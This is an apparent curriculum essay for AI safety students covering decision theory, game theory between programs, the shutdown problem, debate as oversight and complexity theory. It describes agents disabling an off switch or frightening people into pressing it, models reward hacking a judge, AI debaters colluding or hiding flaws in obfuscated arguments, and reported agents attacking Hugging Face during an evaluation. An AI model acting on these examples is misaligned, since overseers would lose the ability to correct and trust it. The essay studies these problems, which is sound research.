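People in AI safety often generalised from examples like this one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley set out their reasoning in order to reject it in his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*. They claimed that certain theorems prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. They concluded that sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility, because such agents won't choose dominated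 strategies.

Thornley went through the theorems people cited and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom most in doubt. It rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where you have no preference between two options and still have none after one is slightly improved. You might feel this way about a Fabergé egg and your lost wedding album, even if someone added a dollar to the egg. If you were indifferent between two pots of $10, by contrast, adding a dollar to one would make you prefer it.

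An agent with gaps in its preferences might give up the egg plus a dollar for the album, then give up the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Petersen's more formal version of this rule. It also notes that the most thorough set of money-pump arguments, by Johan Gustafsson, uses completeness to derive the other axioms.

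According to *Preferences* (Thoma, 2024), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou agrees that rational agents avoid losses they can foresee, but thinks they may still have cyclical preferences.

Some readers objected to the title of Thornley's post because the theorems obviously bear on coherence. Another reader asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. A third argued that a trader could exploit gaps in an agent's preferences by swapping items in whichever direction completes a losing cycle, because an agent with no preference between two items wouldn't object to the swap. The protective policy answers that argument, since an agent that remembers what it gave up has a reason to object.

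The most interesting reply is that an agent that follows the policy may, after a long time, behave as if it had complete preferences from the start, because each choice it makes rules out some later ones. A year later Thornley wrote that nobody had disputed his claim about the theorems. He also allowed that agents trained in the usual way might maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that agents that don't could still be dangerous.

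He is right about the theorems. Whether trained systems have complete preferences is an empirical question, and the reply about long-run behaviour shows that the answer could change as a system gains experience. Even if they do have complete preferences, that would tell us less than people have assumed, because a utility function can rank entire histories. For example, a machine that prints the letter A forever maximises a function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to every other. We can't predict whether an agent will seek power without assumptions about what it values, and the axioms don't supply them.

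### Newcomb's problem

The axioms specify how to rank lotteries but not which lottery to assign to each action. The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which the recommended action depends on that assignment.

You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make.

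Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p. Taking both has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p), because the opaque box is full only if the predictor was wrong. The two are equal when

1,000,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so p = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

An agent that reasons evidentially therefore takes one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip. At 90 percent accuracy, taking one box yields an average of $900,000, and taking both yields an average of $101,000.

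Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The box is already full or empty, so your choice cannot affect its contents. If q is your probability that it is full, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is. Yet people who follow this reasoning usually leave with $1,000, while those who take one box usually leave with a million. Defenders of causal reasoning reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that those who took both boxes could not have done better with the boxes in front of them.

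Software makes the problem less artificial than it looks, because a developer can run a copy of an AI system to find out what it will do before deciding how to treat the original. Soares also cites the argument that people face weaker versions of it all the time, because they routinely guess how others make decisions.

### Causal graphs and intervention

A causal graph is a directed graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Newcomb's problem looks like this:

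```
            decision procedure
             /              \
            v                v
       prediction          choice
            |                |
            v                |
       opaque box            |
             \              /
              v            v
                money won
```

The agent's choice and the contents of the box are correlated because both are caused by how the agent makes decisions. The choice itself does not affect the contents.

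Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, formalized the difference between observing a variable and setting it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, you represent setting a variable by deleting every arrow that points into it, fixing its value and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

Suppose half of all players take one box and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. The opaque box is then full for half the players. If you observe that someone took one box, the probability that the opaque box was full is 0.9, but if you intervene to make her take one box, the probability stays at 0.5. Causal decision theory uses 0.5, so it values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

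Evidential reasoning has trouble with a different case, in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would be evidence of the gene, so on the standard analysis evidential reasoning recommends abstaining, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

Causal graphs also help with ordinary design questions, and the Fields Institute course includes causal models of incentives. Suppose a system chooses which posts to show a user and gets a reward when she clicks. If the graph has a path from the posts through her opinions to her clicks, the system could increase its reward by changing her opinions. A designer who sees this can look for a reward that doesn't depend on that path.

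### Functional and updateless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the same procedure may be running in more than one place. In the graph, this means intervening on the decision procedure at the top, which changes both the prediction and the choice, so the agent takes one box. The agent also smokes in the gene example, because the gene's effect on cancer doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure.

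| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Harmless smoking, shared gene | abstain | smoke | smoke |

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and others developed earlier, is closely related. The agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

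One argument for these theories concerns self-modification. If a causal agent learns on Monday that a predictor will scan it on Tuesday, it has a good causal reason to turn itself into an agent that takes one box, but it has no such reason if the scan took place last week. It would therefore rewrite itself into an agent whose choices depend on the date of the scan, and it would see nothing wrong with that.

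The philosopher William MacAskill published a well-known criticism of functional decision theory in 2019. In his main example, you must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb, which will kill you if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted you would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, even though you would save $100 and certainly die. Its defenders answer that among a trillion trillion agents with this policy, about one dies and the rest each save $100.

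MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. For example, there may be no fact about whether a rough psychological model of you runs your procedure or merely correlates with it. The theory can recommend opposite choices in these two cases, so a tiny change in how the predictor works can reverse the recommendation.

The bomb example seems to be a weaker objection for someone designing an agent than for a person facing the choice. A designer chooses a policy before anyone knows which boxes the agent will face, and can reasonably accept a very rare disaster. The question about shared procedures is a bigger problem for designers, because they would have to define a shared procedure explicitly, and nobody has a general definition.

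Soares mentions one difficulty for updateless decision theory, a problem in which agents seem to do better by being less intelligent. An agent with more computing power than the predictor can work out what the predictor decided, treat that as settled and take both boxes. A predictor that anticipates this leaves the opaque box empty.

### Why "what if I acted otherwise?" is hard to define

All of these theories compare what would happen under different actions. Soares uses a small program to show that the comparison is unclear when the agent is part of the world. This is a slightly rewritten version:

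```
def agent():
    believed = {"low": 1, "high": 2, "medium": 3}
    return believed["high"]

def universe():
    actual = {1: "low", 2: "medium", 3: "high"}
    return actual[agent()]
```

The agent wants the high outcome and believes that action 2 leads to it. In fact, action 2 leads to the medium outcome, and action 3 would have been best. But agent() is a fixed calculation that always returns 2, so asking what would happen if it returned 3 is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. In ordinary logic, a false premise implies anything, so "if agent() returns 3, the outcome is high" and "if agent() returns 3, the outcome is low" are both true.

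Here we can get a sensible answer by erasing agent() from the last line and writing 3 in its place. That stops working once the world contains a predictor. Here is Newcomb's problem with a perfect one:

```
def universe():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == "one" else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == "both" else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

If we replace only the second agent(), which stands for the actual choice, taking both boxes always gives $1,000 more than taking one, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. If we also replace the first agent(), which stands for the prediction, taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000, so functional decision theory recommends taking one. If the predictor uses a different program that happens to give the same answers, the prediction contains no agent() to replace.

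An agent that relies on logical proof can choose the worse option. Suppose it must take either $5 or $10, and it takes $5 as soon as it proves the sentence P: "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing." If it found a proof of P, it would take $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because the agent never takes $10. So the agent's theory can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves P, and if the agent reaches that proof before any better one, it takes the $5. Researchers call such a proof spurious. One patch makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take, but Soares considers the resulting version of updateless decision theory somewhat unsatisfactory.

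### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are common payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. Two AI developers are in this position if each gains by cutting safety tests whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both tested.

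Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Some games have several. If each player gained from cutting tests only when the rival also cut them, then "both test" and "both cut" would both be equilibria, and we couldn't tell from the definition alone which one to expect.

### Programs that read each other's source code

Suppose each player is a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. But a single extra space in one copy makes both defect.

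*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

It is hard to guess what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates".

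1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □A → B.
2. For the same reason, it proves □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Together, these lines give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

The argument works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. A similar argument applies to a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, which is surprising because each sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof uses the same five steps, with "cooperates" replaced by "defects".

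FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 points when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and a stronger theory proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
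|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | defects |
| DefectBot | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates |

The stronger theory is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To know that no such proof exists, you have to know that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove that.

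A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length. How large that limit has to be is one of the open problems Levine (2026) lists in *Math for AI safety*. He also describes programs that simulate their opponent instead of looking for proofs. Each occasionally acts without running a simulation, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

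Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. If the two systems in a debate cooperate instead of exposing each other's mistakes, the judge learns nothing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In its simulations, more information led to more cooperation. Developers who want systems to check one another may therefore have to limit what each can learn about the other.

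### How language models play

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could read strategic code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' descriptive class names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name was a meaningless string.

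Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. In a simulated population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score always won.

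These results provide little evidence about FairBot, because after the first round the programs mostly stopped analysing the opponent's code and responded to its past moves. Such reciprocity can sustain cooperation in repeated games without access to code. The models are also more than a year old. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) is closer to the theory because it uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program, instead of searching for proofs.

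Newer models are very good at standard game-theoretic play. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played 27 games whose exact equilibrium is known. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with zero regret (no other move would have been better) 99 percent of the time, while most other leading models fell to between 87 and 95 percent on the hardest games. This skill doesn't imply cooperation, since the equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once is for both players to defect.

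Behaviour outside such tests has been less orderly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* cites reports that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational from each agent's individual standpoint. Neither equilibrium theory nor the theory of FairBot clearly explains this.

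### The shutdown problem

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if someone switches it off first. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone will press the off switch, and disabling the switch would lower its utility by 1. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and disabling it has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it even if it has no desire to survive.

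If the designers made shutdown attractive by giving it a utility of 12, the agent would do best by getting someone to press the switch, perhaps by frightening them.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, balances the two cases exactly. If someone presses the switch, the agent receives enough utility to make up for what it loses, here 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

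This falls short because the agent has no incentive to keep the switch working. If it could save 0.1 by using the switch's wiring as a spare part, it would, since 10.1 is more than 10. It also has no reason to give a working switch to any successor it builds. And because compensation covers whatever it loses in a shutdown, it plans as if no shutdown will happen. For example, it would accept a contract that brings a small gain if nobody presses the switch and ruins all its work if somebody does.

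A different approach gives the agent a reason to let people decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 6 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4. If the user knows which value is correct and can stop the action, waiting for her decision is worth 3.6. The benefit disappears if the agent becomes certain of what she wants or comes to think she often makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that an AI system must represent uncertainty in order to defer to people. It also recommends lexicographic utilities, which rank outcomes by one consideration and use the next only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom.

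Thornley would drop completeness instead, which is why he thinks the dispute over coherence theorems matters. An agent could have a preferential gap between an early shutdown and a late one, like the gap between the egg and the album, so that slightly improving one option wouldn't make the agent prefer it. The gap removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown but doesn't prevent it from resisting, so the agent also needs a rule against giving anything up to change when shutdown happens. He thinks researchers overlooked this option because they believed that agents with incomplete preferences were bound to be exploitable. The idea is promising, but someone has to show that training can produce such preferences and that they last as the agent gains experience.

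### Which parts of the courses to take

Helm recommended game theory only as an extra, and a reader rightly complained that his list contained no game theory, social choice or mechanism design, which an AI system would need if it dealt with other agents or combined people's preferences. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many rankings into one, which can't always be done neatly. If three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form the same cycle as in the money pump. Anyone who wants to align an AI system with a whole population has to deal with this problem.

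A student needs a decision theory course that covers the four axioms and proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, money pumps, and the debate between causal and evidential reasoning. Soares recommends Martin Peterson's textbook. Philosophy departments usually teach this material. Most courses leave out functional and updateless decision theory, so students have to read the papers on those. Students generally learn causal graphs in a separate causal inference course, and the first few weeks are enough.

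The essential topics in game theory are dominance, Nash equilibrium, randomised strategies, games played in sequence, repeated games and games with hidden information. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to a good result, is worth the extra weeks for anyone who wants to work on debate or other kinds of oversight.

People who study groups of agents should take the whole game theory course, but expected utility, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the idea of an equilibrium are enough for those who train or test single models.

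## Algorithms and computational complexity: what can be checked with limited time

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory such procedures need. Some problems can't be solved even with unlimited time, and many others would take too long to solve in practice. People who oversee AI systems have little time, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Debate between AI systems is a method of oversight based on this idea.

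### Running time

Suppose you have a list of 60 numbers and want to know whether 17 is on it. You look at each number once, so a list of n numbers takes at most n steps. Now suppose you want to know whether some of the numbers add up to 1,000,000. Each number is either in the sum or out of it, so there are 2^60 possible selections, or about 10^18.

A computer that makes a billion checks per second finishes the first search in 60 billionths of a second, but it needs about 36.5 years for the second search if it tries every selection. Adding one more number to the list lengthens the first search by a billionth of a second and doubles the second search to about 73 years. Faster methods exist for the second problem, but their running time still grows exponentially in the hardest cases.

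Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

### Who finds the answer and who checks it

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. A judge with a computer can answer these without help.

NP is the class of problems for which a helper can prove every "yes" answer with evidence that a judge can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to 1,000,000, the helper can show the judge which ones do, and the judge only has to add them. The judge doesn't need to trust the helper or know how she found them.

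PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about who wins a game are in PSPACE. A helper can't prove that a move wins just by showing it to you, because the move has to work against every possible reply.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, matched these classes with ways of training an AI system:

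| Class | Who finds the answer | What the judge does | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | the judge | solves the problem | the system imitates human answers |
| NP | one helper | checks the helper's evidence | the system learns from ratings of its answers |
| PSPACE | two opponents | checks how their exchange ends | two systems debate |

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most experts believe the three classes differ, but nobody has even proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

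### A debate about a formula

Consider the claim that there exists an x such that, for all y, there exists a z that makes this line true:

(x or y) and (not y or z) and (x or not z)

Each letter stands for "true" or "false". Alice argues that the claim is correct, and Bob argues that it is not. Alice chooses values for the letters that follow "there exists", and Bob chooses the value for the letter that follows "for all".

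1. Alice makes x true, which makes the first and third brackets true.
2. Bob makes y true, so the second bracket now depends on z.
3. Alice makes z true.

The judge puts the three values into the line, finds that it is true and declares Alice the winner. Bob could not have won by making y false, because the second bracket would then have been true already. But if Alice had made x false, Bob could have won by making y false, because the first bracket would then have been false.

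Changing the third bracket to "(not y or not z)" makes the claim false. Bob makes y true, and Alice loses because the second bracket is then true only if z is true, and the third only if z is false. In both versions, the debater who is right can always win. The judge therefore gets the right answer if both debaters play their best, although she looks at only one of the eight possible combinations. With 60 letters, she would still look at only one of 2^60.

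Any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a quantified Boolean formula that is only polynomially longer than the original problem. Irving and colleagues concluded that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge works in polynomial time.

The example about prime numbers looks more like an argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. She has to exaggerate at least one count, so she says 16 up to 50 (there are 15) and 10 above it. Bob challenges the first half, and they divide it again. After about seven divisions, Alice is claiming that 49 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 49 is 7 × 7. A range up to 2^60 would take about 60 divisions.

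A judge can also learn a lot from one expert she doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two cards that look the same to her, and an expert claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the cards, swaps them or leaves them alone at random, then shows them to him and asks which she did. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. This is called an interactive proof, and Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs also exist for every problem in PSPACE.

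Unlike debate, Shamir's method is difficult to use when some steps depend on a person's opinion, because it converts the problem into algebra. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-expert protocols for computations that consult an outside source of answers, which could be a human judge.

### Cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials of debate they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people as debaters and questions about physics. Dishonest debaters often used ambiguity to avoid being refuted. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. The first step is true if "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, but the conclusion follows only if it means the ice and the trapped air together. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by switching to the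 meaning that made that step hold.

Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets Bob question copies of Alice as she was when she made the argument, before she knew which step he would attack. If the copies answer consistently, he attacks the step that their answer makes false, and if they don't, he shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can only approximate this, but a developer can restart an AI system from an earlier point in the debate.

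Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that may be exponentially long. The judge never reads that evidence. Cross-examination in effect commits each debater to all of it in advance, so the opponent can point to the small part that is wrong.

### Where the idealisation breaks

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob had to count the primes himself to know which half of Alice's count was wrong. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, so counting the primes with up to 200 binary digits would take about 2^100 steps, which is too many for any real debater.

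Debate has a worse problem when a lie is easy to tell and hard to refute. Let N be the product of two very large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor N to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right. If Alice divides the interval he picks into ten again each round, his chance of guessing right six times in a row is one in a million.

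Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this example Bob could point to the fast test, but a critic often has no such shortcut. The judge then hears one debater insist that the argument has a flaw somewhere and the other deny it, which is also what she would hear if the argument were long and correct and the critic were lying. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

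One solution is to make the debaters write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the honest debater then needs little more computation than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. But the debaters have to produce the entire argument, and the original proposal was attractive because it avoided that.

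### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step division, but Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer to the question is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into smaller claims.
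3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the larger claim, and Alice predicted the direction of the difference, she wins points in proportion to its size. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. When the claim is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true, and Alice's points depend on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

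Bob loses whatever Alice wins. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, and neither player can tell which one is false. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a part and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the part is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she does not benefit from the obfuscation. If all ten parts were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

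The protocol has two main guarantees. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep her average score down using a limited multiple of her computing power. An honest prover can get a positive average score against any estimator if she can answer every smaller claim her argument uses and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion.

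A proof with ten essential steps is not very stable. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he has no idea which, so he doubts each step by only 10 percent yet rejects the conclusion completely. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, Bob has to doubt each of those studies by about 25 percent before he can reject the majority verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, which is 10 for the proof and 4 for the drug studies. A lower ρ also reduces the number of debates needed for training. Over three rounds with ten claims each, Bob would need about 10³ = 1,000 debates to find a single flaw by guessing, while with a ρ of 4, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4³ = 64.

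If an honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. This loses a correct answer but doesn't reward a false one, so it is the safer kind of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter are stable.

I would put more weight on a different limitation.

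The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not how to find it. Training would have to find it. The limit on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. For ten claims that is 2^30, or about a billion, so q has to stay small. Three later co-authors found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem and fixed it in the 2026 revision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this work with another protocol.

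### Experiments with human and model judges

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A small neural network acted as judge and saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

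Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would side with what they already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

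Debate therefore helped people when a single adviser did not, but 57.6 percent is not much better than a coin flip. Barnes and colleagues had set a target of over 90 percent. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

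When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall may be due to chance. Both models knew far more than the human judges at the start, so debate had fewer mistakes to correct.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic assessed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal did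 not improve the results. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate.

Those experiments used debate to judge finished answers, while the original proposal was to train models with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This failure is called reward hacking. With a critic trained from the same model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers.

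The steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training. But debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly, but this judge could be swayed by length. None of these experiments tested prover-estimator debate, so they provide little evidence about whether its guarantees would hold in practice.

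### The case for a cryptography course

A reader of Helm's 2013 list suggested replacing one or more of its computer science courses with cryptography, the study of keeping information secure from an adversary. The reader thought "provable security" was the closest thing yet to a proof that an AI system is safe, and that students should see how far it had got after an enormous amount of work.

A proof of security usually shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. The proof also depends on what counts as breaking the system. In the simplest version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, and the same message always produces the same encrypted text. Recovering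 an arbitrary message may be very hard, but an eavesdropper who knows that the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and see which one matches. Even a proof that rules this out may not cover an attacker who measures how long the computer takes to decrypt.

A student who has seen secure systems fail will ask what a safety theorem assumes about the adversary, the judge and the definition of success. Cryptography is also useful for the theory of debate. The proof for prover-estimator debate relies on computational indistinguishability, a central idea in cryptography. Under this idea, two things count as the same if no efficient procedure can tell them apart. Cryptographic hardness also limits what anyone can establish by inspecting a neural network in feasible time.

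The course is a poor substitute for algorithms or machine learning. Someone who trains or tests models can learn the same caution from a few weeks studying definitions of security and famous security failures.

### Which parts of the courses to take

A student needs to learn running-time analysis, recursion, graph search, randomised algorithms and dynamic programming from an algorithms course. Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, and reinforcement learning uses it for planning. The student can learn specialised data structures later.

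The essential topics in a complexity course are P, NP, reductions and NP-completeness, which identifies the hardest problems in NP. People who want to work on debate also need PSPACE, formulas with alternating quantifiers, randomised computation and interactive proofs. They also need to know about oracles, imaginary devices that answer a certain kind of question in one step, because papers on debate use them to represent human judgement. Many undergraduate courses stop at NP-completeness, but Michael Sipser's textbook, which Irving and colleagues cite for their theorem, covers the later topics. Advanced courses spend much of their time on proofs that particular problems require large circuits, which few safety researchers will need.

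## Linear algebra: reading what a neural network represents

Linear algebra is the study of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which turn one vector into another. Researchers who want to know what an AI system computed to produce its text have to work with its activations, which are vectors. Many of their methods for finding or changing a concept inside a network require little mathematics beyond a good first course in linear algebra.

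### One layer by hand

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In real models the vector has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the steps.

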